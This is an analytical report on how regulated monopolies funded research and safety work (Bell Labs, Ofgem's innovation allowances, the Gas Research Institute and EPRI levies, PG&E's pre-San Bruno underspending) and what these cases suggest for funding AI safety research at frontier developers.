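Bell's customers did not always get the results of its well-funded research quickly. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225 of them. Some unused patents are normal for a laboratory that studies basic science, but there are clearer cases of delay. A Bell Labs researcher developed an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded. Independent telephone companies offered coloured telephones in 1926, but Bolter and colleagues report that Bell customers had to wait until 1955.

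AT&T also stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment until the government intervened. Economists have studied two antitrust settlements to estimate how much innovation AT&T's monopoly prevented.

The first dates from 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, partly because the Department of Defense lobbied to preserve the company. In exchange, it had to license 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone, and could not enter businesses outside telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of Bell's patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners. They matched the patents by year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more often than they otherwise would have. About 70% of the increase came from small, young companies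 and individual inventors.

But the researchers found no increase in the telephone equipment industry, where Bell still controlled the main customers. A free patent was of little use to a company that could not connect its telephone to the network. Transistors, by contrast, had plenty of buyers in other industries.

The 1956 settlement changed what Bell studied more than how much it spent on research. Staff at Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this partly to cost-of-service regulation, which gave the company little reason to cut its research budget. But Bell moved its work towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

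To study the 1984 break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. They counted patents by US inventors before and after AT&T agreed to the settlement in 1982. They also estimated what Bell itself would have done without the break-up, using other companies whose earlier patenting had followed a similar path.

| Patents per year, 1982–1990 | Estimated effect of the break-up |
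|---|---|
| All US inventors, in Bell's technologies | up 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) |
| US inventors outside the Bell companies | up 21% (8% to 34%) |
| Bell System and its successors | down 107, or 24% |
| Bell's most cited patents | up 16, or 37% |

The total increase was about 1,065 patents a year, roughly ten times the number Bell lost. Research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so the increase probably wasn't only due to companies filing patents more readily. The increase was 16% when the economists left out software and data patents, which other rule changes had affected.

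The estimate for Bell is less reliable. Its comparison for total patents gave IBM a weight of 49%, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that freed IBM to patent more, the method would exaggerate Bell's decline. The study also ends in 1990, too soon to measure the full effect on research that might take decades to pay off, and patents are a poor measure of such research. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes, but customers still paid the fee in two of those years.

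More companies trying different ideas gave telephone customers better products. More competition between AI developers might similarly produce better models but, as Vipra and Korinek warn, less safety research.

### What protected the budget

Charging customers for research clearly helped Bell Labs. It paid for work that might not produce anything useful for many years, and under the formula AT&T used after 1974, shareholders gained little by cutting that work. But AT&T became less willing to fund long-term research as it lost its monopoly, even though its long-distance prices remained regulated after the break-up.

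A secure monopoly was probably more important. AT&T provided local service to about 85% of US telephones, so a better amplifier or switch could save money across most of the country. AT&T could also expect to be running the same network when a 20-year project finished. An AI developer has much less reason to expect such stability, and a competitor may benefit from its research first.

The legal duties to fund research were weaker than they looked. The licence contract required AT&T to do continuous research, but AT&T controlled most of the companies it had signed the contract with. California regulators could reject costs, but they did not require Pacific or AT&T to spend a minimum amount on research. The 1956 settlement required Bell to share its existing patents and stay in telecommunications, but it left AT&T to decide how much research to do.

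That left much to AT&T's managers. The National Research Council gives them considerable credit for understanding the value of fundamental research and giving scientists freedom to pursue it. US electric utilities also had captive customers and could recover research costs, but none built a laboratory of comparable standing. Regulation and monopoly made Bell Labs affordable, but AT&T's managers chose to fund it.

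Regulators could adapt the licence fee to AI. A 1% charge on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $170 million. They would have to apply the charge to every developer so that customers could not avoid it, and each developer would still have to spend the money well.

However, Bell's managers usually had a commercial reason to want their researchers to succeed, because better equipment made the network cheaper to run or more useful to customers. Safety research sometimes conflicts with a company's commercial interests, because its most important finding may be that the company should delay a product or not release it. Bell's managers hid the answering machine their researchers had invented because they thought it would reduce demand for telephone calls. An AI company that fears for its sales could similarly hide evidence that its model is dangerous.

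Bell's slowness also suggests a possible advantage of monopoly. AT&T could wait decades to introduce a useful product without losing many customers, which was bad for telephone users. An AI developer with the same protection from competition would lose few customers by holding back a dangerous model for months while researchers worked on it. But it could just as easily ignore the researchers, unless someone outside the company could see their results and stop the release.

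## British electricity networks and US research institutes: customer-funded research

Research spending at AT&T kept growing for several years after the 1984 break-up. Britain broke up its state-owned electricity industry in 1990, and research by the companies that replaced it fell sharply. In 2005 the regulator began letting network companies charge customers for most of the cost of new research, and customers are still paying for such work in 2026. In the United States, gas customers began paying a levy to a separate research institute in 1978. Both countries set money aside for research, as a regulator might do for safety research at an AI developer. But as at Bell Labs, most of the work offered companies and their customers more direct benefits than AI safety research might.

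### The fall in British research

Until 1990 the Central Electricity Generating Board had a monopoly on electricity generation and transmission in England and Wales. The government then split it into three generating companies and one transmission company and began to privatise them. Generators competed to sell power, and customers could eventually choose a supplier. The transmission company and the local distribution companies remained monopolies, and a regulator, now called Ofgem, capped their prices.

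*Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) reports that research spending by the generation and transmission companies declined after privatisation and did not recover much in the 2000s. Patenting held up at first but had fallen a long way by 2000, so the companies saved money for years before the loss became visible. If an AI developer cut its safety research, a price regulator would likewise see lower costs in the first year, while any harm might not appear until a later generation of models.

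Research fell across the European Union too. Jamasb and Pollitt cite these estimates, in 2004 prices:

| Who paid for electricity research | 1985 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity suppliers | €3,774 million | €1,063 million | −72% |
| National governments | €4,692 million | €1,916 million | −59% |
| European Union | €557 million | €425 million | −24% |
| Equipment manufacturers | about €7,900 million | about €7,900 million | almost none |

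Most EU countries did not open their electricity markets to competition until the late 1990s, and readers cannot tell from only two dates how much of the fall came before then. Governments also cut their research by more than half, which privatisation does not directly explain.

### Competition, price caps and nuclear research

The decline of nuclear power explains part of the fall in British research. Government energy research was already shrinking by 1980, a decade before privatisation. Excluding nuclear research, government spending had reached a record level by 2010. Jamasb and Pollitt cite an earlier study that attributed a third of the benefits of privatisation to the end of the nuclear building programme. Some of the lost research therefore served a technology that Britain had stopped building, and customers may not have missed it. But companies outside the nuclear industry stopped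 patenting too.

Two studies that Jamasb and Pollitt summarise give better evidence on competition. Kim and colleagues (2012) studied 70 electricity generating companies in 15 countries from 1990 to 2008. Companies spent less on research where governments had created a wholesale market, given competitors access to the networks or let customers choose their supplier. Creating a wholesale market was most strongly associated with lower spending. Sanyal and Cohen (2009) followed 195 US utilities from 1990 to 2000 and found that deregulation reduced their research spending when it happened.

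Because these studies cover many companies, a single country's retreat from nuclear power is unlikely to explain their results. But governments did not choose at random where to deregulate. They may have acted first where electricity was expensive, and companies there might have cut research anyway. Large foreign companies also bought most of Britain's fossil fuel power stations, and their British subsidiaries lost the capacity to do research. One of these buyers, the French company EdF, halved its own research spending as a share of sales between 2000 and 2007.

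The network companies had no rivals in their areas, so competition cannot directly explain their weak research. Ofgem came to worry that price caps encouraged the companies to seek quick savings and neglect research that took longer to pay off, according to Pöyry's *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), a consultants' report on a later research fund. The companies complained that they could lose money on failed projects but would have to pass the gains from successful ones to customers at the next price review.

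Suppose a network company spends £10 million on research at the start of a five-year price cap, and the results save it £3 million a year from the fourth year. The company keeps £6 million before the regulator resets prices, so its shareholders lose £4 million. Customers could gain £3 million a year for decades afterwards, but the company has no financial reason to start the project.

This argument is sound, but the evidence that price caps caused a fall in research is weaker than the evidence on competition. The transmission company came under a price cap when it lost its connection to the power stations, so its record cannot separate the effects of the two changes on research. The distribution companies seem to have spent little on research even before privatisation, so their history is better evidence that price caps failed to encourage research than that the caps reduced it.

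A frontier AI developer under a price cap would have to share the benefits of its research with customers, and competitors could use any findings it published.

Innovation in the wider electricity industry held up much better than research at the utilities. Electricity's share of all UK patents stayed roughly stable after privatisation, and the large international equipment manufacturers patented more, although they did little of this work in Britain. In the United States, by contrast, Sanyal and Ghosh (2013) found that patenting by equipment makers fell by about 20% after a 1992 deregulation law. Jamasb and Pollitt point out that the study does not explain why patenting had risen by about 50% in the six years before.

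AI developers also have large suppliers, which could take over some research on faster chips and more efficient computing. But a chip company has little commercial reason to study whether a customer's model deceives people, so suppliers would be less likely to replace lost safety research.

### Paying network companies to innovate

Ofgem introduced the Innovation Funding Incentive in 2005. Distribution companies could recover up to 90% of their innovation spending from customers, subject to a limit of 1% of turnover. In the example above, shareholders would pay £1 million instead of £10 million and still keep £6 million of savings, so the project would earn them £5 million.

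The same rule would do less to encourage research that saves the company nothing. A $50 million safety research programme would cost an AI developer's shareholders $5 million instead of $50 million, but they would still be financially better off without it.

In 2010 Ofgem added the Low Carbon Networks Fund (LCNF), which offered up to £500 million over five years. Companies could recover part of the cost of small projects they chose themselves. They also competed for up to £64 million a year to run larger trials, which Ofgem chose with help from an expert panel. A further £100 million was available to reward successful or especially valuable projects. Ofgem approved only about £250 million, for 23 large projects and 42 small ones.

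The new fund increased research spending and did not simply replace existing budgets. Pöyry found that the distribution companies' total research spending rose, while spending from other sources stayed fairly constant. However, most of the other money also came from customers, through the 2005 scheme, so Pöyry's figures provide little evidence of how much research the companies would fund with their own money.

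Companies also hired more technical staff and set up dedicated innovation teams. At at least four of the six companies, some staff moved into the main business with their projects, which made it more likely that someone would use the results. Jamasb and Pollitt warn that sudden increases in funding may have limited effect because research capacity takes time to build. An AI developer that had dismissed its safety team would face the same problem when funding resumed.

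The utilities' patenting did not recover. Most of the projects tested equipment that manufacturers had already developed and owned, so the network companies often had nothing to patent. Patents are a poor measure of such trials, but the trials also did not recreate the research the utilities had lost.

### Was the money well spent?

Pöyry estimated that by 2016 the LCNF had produced benefits worth about a third of its cost. It forecast net benefits of 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost, counting savings up to 2031. The companies supplied the data. Pöyry compared similar projects and questioned inconsistencies, but it had no independent source to check the data against.

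The forecast also depends on what the companies would have done without the fund. Academic experts thought the companies had innovated little before it began, so Pöyry assumed that only 20% of the reported benefits would have happened anyway. If the companies had already been strongly committed to innovation, Pöyry's scale would have put that share at about 100%, and almost none of the benefits would have been attributed to the fund.

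Ofgem estimated net benefits of around £1 billion, or three times the cost, if the companies that ran the trials adopted the technology, and £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion if companies adopted it across Great Britain. Despite this favourable evaluation, Ofgem then told the networks to deliver more innovation for less money, and Network (2017), a trade magazine, reported that Ofgem planned to trim the funding competition that had replaced the LCNF.

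AI safety research would be even harder to evaluate. An electricity company can measure how much it saves by delaying the purchase of a new cable, but the harm avoided by preventing an accident is hard to measure.

### The allowances in 2026

Ofgem now funds research through two main schemes. The Network Innovation Allowance gives each company its own budget for early-stage projects. Companies can spend the money only on these projects and lose whatever they don't spend, so the allowance works much like a one-way balancing account. The Strategic Innovation Fund is a competition for larger, more ambitious projects. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the competition, but Ofgem decides which projects receive money.

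| Scheme | Money from customers | Who chooses projects |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Funding Incentive, from 2005 | Up to 90% of spending, with a limit of 1% of turnover | The company |
| Low Carbon Networks Fund, 2010–2015 | Up to £500 million offered, about £250 million approved | The company for small projects, Ofgem for large ones |
| Strategic Innovation Fund, from 2021 | £450 million offered, £267.9 million awarded by early 2026 | Ofgem |
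| Network Innovation Allowance, 2026–2031 | £258.5 million | The company, under Ofgem's rules |
| Strategic Innovation Fund, 2026–2031 | About £500 million | Ofgem |

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), which covers electricity transmission and gas networks, gives the amounts for 2026 to 2031. Electricity distribution companies stay under an earlier price control until March 2028. The two new budgets total about £760 million over five years, equivalent to 2.6% of the £28.7 billion of investment that Ofgem approved in advance for the same companies.

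A company has to argue for its allowance at each price review. The networks asked for £328.6 million for 2026 to 2031. Ofgem first proposed £215.4 million, then settled on £258.5 million after the networks supplied more evidence. The gas company SGN asked for £30.7 million, and Ofgem first offered £6.2 million, then raised this to £24.3 million. An AI safety team might struggle to plan for five years with that much uncertainty, especially if it had to justify research on models that did not yet exist.

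Ofgem also decides which subjects the allowance covers. From 2026 it excludes research on hydrogen heating and carbon capture, because the future of gas is uncertain and Ofgem thinks gas customers have already paid enough for this work. Eight respondents to its consultation objected, and some warned that the decision would stall important research. Ofgem has a reasonable case, since customers may never use hydrogen heating. But a regulator applying the same reasoning to AI could reject research on future dangers because nobody knows how likely they are.

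Setting money aside does not guarantee that companies will use it. By early 2026 Ofgem had awarded 60% of the Strategic Innovation Fund's first £450 million. Awards fell from £106.2 million in the second round to £12.9 million in the fourth, although the fourth was still open to some applications. Innovate UK's *Impact Report* (2026) suggests that companies may have been busy preparing for their next price review or waiting for better terms.

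Innovate UK also found that projects on network resilience or flexible use of electricity were more likely to progress to large trials than projects on low-carbon heat and transport. About 28% of early resilience projects reached a large trial, compared with 13% of those on heat and transport. Innovate UK concluded that companies generally propose work close to their core business that saves them money, "rather than projects where benefits accrue outside the networks". This seriously weakens the analogy with AI, because much safety research protects people outside the company.

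Ofgem is trying to correct this tendency. Companies normally contribute 10% of a project's cost, but Ofgem can now waive this for very risky projects whose benefits go mainly to consumers or others outside the networks. It also plans to let outsiders propose projects that would help consumers but are unlikely to help the companies, though the companies do not have to take them up. A similar scheme for AI would let an outside researcher suggest an experiment on a developer's model, but the developer could refuse to run it.

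Innovate UK estimates that current projects could produce £31.3 billion of benefits by 2050, more than 100 times the money awarded. Environmental benefits make up 48% of the total and financial benefits only 23%. Innovate UK reduced the companies' estimates because many had overstated benefits or left out later costs, but its total still assumes that every project goes into use and delivers the expected benefits. Only about 20% of completed early-stage projects had gone on to large trials.

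Public reporting is also weak. The consumer charity Citizens Advice reviewed 75 projects under the two schemes in *Making Innovation Count*. Only 40% of those under the company allowances gave a breakdown of costs or funding sources, and more than 60% of the completed ones were vague about what would happen next. Ofgem has promised closer oversight, but almost all respondents to its consultation warned it not to slow innovation with paperwork. An AI regulator would also have to choose between closer oversight and less paperwork for researchers.

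### Customers or taxpayers?

In an earlier talk, *Why and How to subsidise Energy R+D* (2014), Pollitt argues that customer funding works like a regressive tax. If two households with incomes of £15,000 and £60,000 each pay £10 a year for research through their electricity bills, the poorer one pays four times as large a share of its income. Many of the benefits are environmental or arrive decades later, so today's poorer customers may get little in return. Pollitt would prefer to fund public research from general taxation.

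The objection also applies to AI safety research that mainly protects the public or future generations. A levy on subscriptions would charge a student the same as a rich subscriber on the same plan, while people who never used AI would benefit without paying. But AI subscriptions are less necessary than electricity, and large businesses could pay most of a levy based on revenue.

Government funding is not necessarily more secure, as the cuts in Britain and across the EU showed. A tax-funded safety programme would spread the cost more fairly, but it would have to compete with schools and hospitals for money each year.

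### The Gas Research Institute

The American levy began after gas shortages in the 1970s. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and its predecessor wanted more research on gas supply and conservation, and the industry formed the Gas Research Institute in 1976. The institute planned a research programme and paid laboratories, universities and others to carry it out.

FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that from 1978 to 1992 pipeline companies added the same surcharge to each unit of gas they delivered and passed the money to the institute. FERC wanted to spread the cost as widely as possible because the benefits were also widespread. As long as customers paid the full price for transport, the surcharge cost the pipelines nothing, so they had no financial reason to oppose it.

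Courts reviewed FERC's decisions on the programme. In 1981 a federal appeals court allowed gas customers to be charged for research on products such as furnaces and water heaters, because efficient appliances would conserve gas and help keep prices down. Industrial gas users later challenged similar research, and in 1989 the court told FERC to consider whether the research would benefit the customers paying for it. Like California's test for the Bell licence fee, this test could exclude AI safety research that mainly protects people who aren't customers.

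Competition then undermined the levy. By the late 1980s many customers could demand discounts, but each member pipeline company still owed the institute a fixed sum. Suppose a company owes $2 million a year and collects it by adding 2 cents to each of 100 million units of gas. A factory that uses 30 million units threatens to switch to oil unless the company takes 2 cents off its price. The company agrees, and must now cover $600,000 of the levy itself each year.

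Two pipeline companies, ANR and United Gas, resigned from the institute, saying that their shareholders were paying for research in this way. To keep the others, FERC approved a settlement that let pipelines drop the surcharge when they gave a discount and pass on only what they collected. It first applied to the 1994 research programme. In the example, the institute would now lose the $600,000. To recover it, the institute would have to raise the charge to almost 2.9 cents per unit for the remaining customers, who had no alternative supplier.

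An AI levy could fail in the same way. Large businesses can negotiate discounts or run downloadable models that the levy might not cover, while small subscribers have less bargaining power. To avoid this, the government would have to apply the levy to every provider, including foreign ones, and forbid discounts on it.

FERC proposed almost exactly that for gas in 1997. It wanted all interstate pipelines, whether or not they belonged to the institute, to collect a compulsory surcharge, with no discounts, for "core" projects in areas such as safety, the environment, basic research and energy efficiency. The institute had identified $90 million of these projects that year. Companies and customers would pay voluntarily for the rest, which the institute expected to cost $45 million to $70 million, bringing the total to between $135 million and $160 million a year.

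This division would suit AI fairly well. Every developer could pay for research on dangers to the public, while companies that wanted more reliable products could pay for that work themselves. Areas that contain both kinds of work, such as alignment research, would be difficult to classify. The same difficulty arose for gas, where FERC found that six of the institute's twelve research areas might contain both.

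The proposal never took effect. In 1998 pipelines, customers and other groups reached a settlement that reduced the surcharge over seven years and ended it by 31 December 2004. The Fertilizer Institute, which opposed later extensions, said the research institute had collected $688 million under this agreement, or about $98 million a year on average over the seven years.

In 2000 the institute combined with another research body to form the Gas Technology Institute, which asked FERC in 2004 for a new surcharge of 0.56 cents per dekatherm, a unit of energy, to raise $48 million a year. A household using 70 dekatherms a year would have paid about 39 cents, while a fertiliser plant using 10 million would have paid $56,000. Lorenzetti (2004), in *GTI debates*, reports that the American Gas Association and the US Department of Transportation supported an extension. Opponents included groups representing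 gas producers and industrial users.

FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected the request because the new institute was bound by the 1998 settlement. In 1997, FERC had argued that the research benefited consumers and that voluntary funding would not support enough of it. The levy ended because the people paying it had negotiated an end date, not because FERC had found the research worthless.

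### Free-riding and the Electric Power Research Institute

At a conference in 1997, the economist William Hogan, who sat on the Gas Research Institute's board, explained why voluntary funding was failing. A company that stopped paying would still benefit from research that others funded. If every company reasoned this way, nobody would pay and the research would stop.

Suppose ten companies each pay $10 million towards a $100 million research programme, and each receives $15 million in benefits. If one stops paying and the programme shrinks to $90 million, that company's benefit falls to $13.5 million, but it saves $10 million, so it is $8.5 million better off. If all ten stop, each loses its net gain of $5 million. Competition strengthens the incentive to stop paying, because a company can use the money it saves to undercut those that still pay.

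US electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the early 1970s, when Congress was considering a tax on electricity to pay for federal research. EPRI relied from the start on voluntary contributions from its members, based largely on their size. State regulators generally let the companies recover the money from customers.

Utilities could easily share research while they had separate monopoly territories, because a company in Ohio lost nothing if one in Florida used the same results. As states prepared for competition in the 1990s, utilities became more eager to save money and keep useful findings to themselves. Some reduced their contributions or left, and EPRI's income fell. EPRI responded by letting members pay only for the programmes they wanted. This gave companies a reason to stay, but broad research that no single member valued highly became harder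 to fund.

EPRI could also reserve many of its results for members. In the example above, a company that lost access when it stopped paying would give up $15 million of benefits to save $10 million, so it would stay. Restricting AI safety research in this way would be dangerous. If an institute discovered how to stop models from helping people build weapons, the public would want every developer to use the method, including those that had refused to pay for it.

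### Company allowances and outside institutes

British network companies hold their own allowances, whereas the two American institutes received money from many companies.

| | British company allowance | Gas Research Institute levy | EPRI contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the projects | The company, under Ofgem's rules | The institute, with FERC's approval | EPRI and its members |
| Who could use the results | Companies had to share lessons, but equipment makers often owned the technology | The institute aimed for benefits across the industry | Mainly the members |
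| Who could cut the money | Ofgem at price reviews, or the company by not spending it | FERC, or pipelines that resigned or gave discounts | Each member |

An AI developer's own researchers would have the great advantage of working with its unreleased models, and they could start studying a new problem as soon as they noticed it. But the British experience suggests that a company will favour research that helps its own business, even when customers cover almost all of the cost.

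An outside institute might choose research more independently but still serve the industry that paid for it. The American Gas Association attributed gas's 67% share of the market for heating new homes mainly to better technology, and appliance makers said they might have to abandon gas products without the institute's programmes. Such research helped customers, but it also helped gas companies compete with electricity. An institute controlled by AI developers could similarly favour research that made their products easier to sell. The 1998 gas settlement addressed this risk by reserving a third of the board's seats for consumers and public interest groups.

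A regulator could use both methods, with an allowance for work on unreleased models and a levy for independent research. A laboratory could develop a better gas furnace without a pipeline company's help, but independent researchers cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Unless the law gave them access, a developer could pay the whole levy and still prevent the research most likely to delay its next release.

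## Pacific Gas and Electric: safety money collected from customers

British network companies lose any research allowance they do not spend. California gave Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of the state, far more freedom over the money it collected from customers for safety. After one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, auditors working for the state regulator reported that PG&E had cut safety budgets while earning more than its permitted profit. The company's experts replied that it had spent more than the regulator had approved.

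### The San Bruno explosion

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline ruptured under a residential area of San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

Federal investigators found that PG&E had installed a badly welded section of pipe in 1956 and that its inspection programme later failed to find it, according to the California Senate's *Gas Safety Retrospective*. They also criticised the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company, for not noticing that the programme was inadequate.

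The bad weld dated from 1956, before the budget cuts, but the cuts may explain why nobody found it. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), which represented customers before the commission, said PG&E had admitted that sending an inspection device through the pipe would have revealed the defects. PG&E had used a cheaper method that examined the pipe from outside.

### Why approved money can go unspent

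The California Public Utilities Commission's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016) explains how a rate case leads to a budget. About every three years, PG&E forecasts how much money it will need, using plans it made at least two years before it spends the money. The commission approves amounts for broad categories of work, and the company then decides which projects to fund. It may move money between projects or postpone them, because storms and newly discovered leaks can change its priorities. The commission expects it to have good reasons for these changes, but if total spending falls, shareholders keep the savings until the next rate case because of regulatory lag.

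The incentive to underspend is stronger for operating costs than for capital investment. A company that spends too little on new pipes gains in the short term but ends up with a smaller rate base and lower profits later. Cutting operating costs does not reduce its later profits in this way. Safety researchers' salaries are an operating cost, so they would be among the easiest savings for an AI developer to make.

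PG&E had even more freedom with its gas transmission business, which ran the large pipelines. In every year but one from 1997 to 2010, the commission set this business's prices by approving a negotiated settlement. Some settlements fixed the total revenue without specifying amounts for maintenance or new pipes.

In a 2004 decision on other settlements, the commission let PG&E spend its revenue "as it sees fit", but warned that this did not allow the company to neglect maintenance and that customers should not have to pay twice for the same work. The warnings gave the commission grounds to object at the next rate case, but unspent money did not automatically go back to customers.

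### What the auditors found

The commission hired Overland Consulting to audit PG&E's accounts. In December 2011, Overland found that the gas transmission business had collected $430 million more since March 1998 than it needed to earn its authorised return. Overland said PG&E had used the surplus for general corporate purposes. PG&E's own expert estimated that the business had earned shareholders an average of 14.6% a year from 1999 to 2010, while the authorised return averaged about 11.2%.

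The $430 million PG&E earned above its authorised return makes it hard to argue that the company could not afford more inspections. The figure is not an estimate of unspent safety money, because a company can also beat its authorised return by selling more or by saving on other costs.

PG&E's internal documents are more direct evidence of cuts. Wetzell (2014), the judge in the commission's investigation, reviewed them in *Presiding Officer's Decision*. The number of unionised maintenance workers in gas transmission fell from a peak of 302 to 220 between 1998 and 2010. PG&E inspected an average of 125 miles of pipe a year from the inside between 2005 and 2008, but only 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. According to a 2008 document, its engineers would "strongly prefer" internal inspection for high-stress pipes, but this was "not financially viable at current funding rates". That year, managers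 approved only 76% of the maintenance budget the gas transmission business requested.

Overland reported in 2013 that, from 1999 to 2010, PG&E failed to spend more than $50 million that customers had paid for work on the smaller distribution pipes that carry gas to homes (Van Derbeken, *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, *San Francisco Chronicle*). From 2003 to 2010 the distribution business also collected $202 million more than its authorised profit allowed. That figure included savings on billing and administration as well as on safety, and Overland could not say exactly where the money went. The Associated Press's *Audit* gives the average return to shareholders over those years as 12.7%, compared with an authorised 11.3%.

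PG&E disputed some of these findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received from customers. Its claim about spending could be true without contradicting the audit, which covered an earlier period.

Van Derbeken also reported that until 2007, PG&E managers received bonuses if their crews found fewer leaks. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to inspect the whole distribution system again, and the average number of serious leaks its crews reported each year rose almost tenfold. An AI developer could make the same mistake by paying managers bonuses for fewer safety incidents.

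### Two experts, two baselines

In a March 2013 brief, the commission's safety staff (Consumer Protection and Safety Division, 2013) argued that PG&E had underspent on gas transmission by $156 million from 1997 to 2010. Their expert, Gary Harpster, compared actual spending with the amounts he thought the commission had approved. PG&E's expert, O'Loughlin, made the same kind of comparison and found that the company had overspent by about $305 million. The consultancy Brattle, which prepared the company's analysis, says in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* that over 12 years PG&E spent at least as much as its authorised revenue allowed for.

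| Gas transmission and storage, 1997–2010 | Staff's expert | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Approved operating and maintenance costs | $1,021 million | $1,058 million |
| Actual operating and maintenance costs | $981 million | $1,101 million |
| Approved capital spending | $1,733 million | $1,355 million |
| Actual capital spending | $1,616 million | $1,617 million |
| Overall result | about $156 million underspent | about $305 million overspent |

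The experts agreed almost exactly on how much PG&E had spent on capital. They disagreed by $378 million about how much the commission had approved, because most of the settlements did not include a figure. Harpster generally used the forecasts that PG&E had filed to justify its prices, while O'Loughlin worked backwards from the revenue in the settlements.

Suppose a company forecasts that it needs $100 million, accepts a revenue settlement that seems to allow $60 million, and spends $80 million. It has spent $20 million less than it forecast and $20 million more than the settlement seemed to allow.

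Most of the disagreement came from 2008 to 2010, when PG&E spent $610 million on capital. Harpster put the approved amount at $662 million, and O'Loughlin, PG&E's expert, put it at $335 million. PG&E's own method, based on its budgets, gave $616 million. By that measure, the company had spent roughly what the commission approved, and the staff pointed out that PG&E could produce no internal document showing the large overspending O'Loughlin described.

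Harpster's estimate of $156 million in total underspending is also open to question. For 2010, he rejected PG&E's 2007 forecast of $100 million as unusually low and used one from March 2010, which works out at about $191 million. The settlement had already fixed prices by then, so that forecast could not have influenced them. Had he used the 2007 forecast, his estimate would have been about $65 million.

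The experts also used different forecasts for 2003. O'Loughlin extended one from 1996, while Harpster used one that PG&E had filed in January 2003, after expanding its pipelines. Harpster excluded $21.8 million in operating costs that PG&E incurred because of the explosion, since he thought customers should never have to pay for them. O'Loughlin thought PG&E would have spent some of that money anyway.

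O'Loughlin reasonably argued that a company cannot misuse money it never received. If a company settles for less than it asked for, its original forecast is a poor measure of what customers paid. But PG&E was earning well above its authorised return, so it could have spent more on its pipelines and still made the profit the commission intended.

The best evidence of underspending is for 2004, the one year when the commission decided the amounts itself. The two experts largely agreed that PG&E spent about $70 million less than the approved amount that year. Some of that money may not have been for safety, because PG&E's accounts did not separate safety from other operating costs.

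### What the regulator decided

Wetzell concluded that neither expert's method could show whether PG&E had spent more or less than the approved amounts in the other 13 years. He thought the more important question was whether the company had spent enough to operate safely. O'Loughlin had accepted that this was separate from how much revenue the settlements provided.

Wetzell ruled against PG&E on that question. California law requires utilities to provide safe service, and he found that the company's budget cuts from January 2008 until the explosion were an unsafe practice that broke this law. He relied mainly on the internal documents, which PG&E had not rebutted.

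Commission president Picker (2015) wrote in a proposed decision that PG&E had deferred some needed pipeline investment even though the commission had allowed it to recover the cost of such work from customers. In April 2015 the commission penalized PG&E $1.6 billion for safety violations, poor records and other failures, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline*. Shareholders had to pay for $850 million of safety improvements, a $300 million fine, $400 million of customer bill credits and about $50 million of other remedies.

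An earlier proposal would have fined PG&E $950 million and required no shareholder-funded improvements. Picker moved much of the fine into safety work because he wanted the penalty to make the pipelines safer. Most of the $850 million was for capital projects, but PG&E could not add them to its rate base, so shareholders would earn no return on them. A regulator could similarly order an AI developer to pay for safety research out of profit after a serious failure, but the harm would already have happened.

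### Accounts that return unspent money

A regulator can remove the profit from underspending by putting safety money in a balancing account, which compares what customers paid for a purpose with what the company spent on it. Suppose the regulator approves $50 million for safety work:

| Type of allowance | Company spends $30 million | Company spends $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shareholders gain $20 million | Shareholders lose $10 million |
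| One-way balancing account | Customers get $20 million back | Shareholders lose $10 million |
| Two-way balancing account | Customers get $20 million back | Customers pay the extra $10 million if the regulator finds it reasonable |

A one-way account protects customers from paying for work that never happens. But it gives the company no financial reason to save money within the limit, and a clear reason to stop spending once it reaches the limit. If an AI developer discovered a new danger after spending its full allowance, its shareholders would have to pay for any further research. A two-way account would solve that problem but weaken the developer's reason to control costs.

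California also uses memorandum accounts, in which a company records extra costs and later asks permission to charge customers for them. PG&E has one for internal pipeline inspections beyond the number the commission originally funded, and recorded $92 million in it for 2022. PG&E can now seek to recover the cost of doing more of the inspections it once cut back.

### What the spending reports revealed

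The commission's 2016 report was the first in a planned series comparing approved and actual safety spending at California's large energy utilities. It found that PG&E had spent $7.99 billion in 2014 and 2015, 1% less than the approved $8.06 billion. However, PG&E could ask customers to reimburse $172 million of this spending through other accounts. Excluding that $172 million, PG&E spent $242 million, or 3%, less than approved.

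The gap between approved and actual spending was much larger in some categories than in the total. The commission had approved about $64 million over the two years for electricity maps and records, but PG&E spent only about $10 million. The company attributed this to delayed projects and lower mapping costs. It included some of the delayed projects in its next request for money, so without a report like this, customers could easily have paid for the same work twice.

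PG&E also spent $143 million less than approved on its main programme for replacing gas distribution pipes. It explained that it had decided to replace more of the small pipes that connect individual buildings, and the category that included this work went about $90 million over budget. That could account for nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. Such a change may well have improved safety, and a rule forcing PG&E to follow its original plan would have prevented it.

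The report did not cover gas transmission, the part of the business that ran the San Bruno pipeline, because the commission set its prices separately. The report therefore could not show whether PG&E had corrected the spending problems that prompted the reform.

### Risk-based rate cases

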